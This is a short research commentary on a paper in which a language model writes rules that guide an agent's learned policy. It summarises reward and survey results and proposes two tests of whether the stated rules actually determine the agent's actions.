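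After 2,000 training steps, the system earned more reward on all three tasks than a standard reinforcement learning method trained for the same number of steps. With 50 times as much training, the standard method outperformed it on the two device tasks but not on heat warnings. In a survey of 40 people, more preferred the system's explanations than preferred those of a language model that reasoned without rules. The survey didn't test whether the rule led to the action.

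In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, a language model writes rules that describe successful behaviour, and the agent then learns a new policy guided by them. This can work even when the rules don't fully describe the policy, so reading them may not be enough to predict the agent's actions.

Two tests would show how far a rule determines the action. In the first, a person or another model predicts the action from the rule and the situation, without seeing the earlier reasoning. This test needs a separate score for each action, because some actions, such as warnings, may be rare. In the second, the analyst keeps the situation and the reasoning fixed and substitutes a candidate rule that calls for a different action. If the action stays the same, the original rule didn't determine it.
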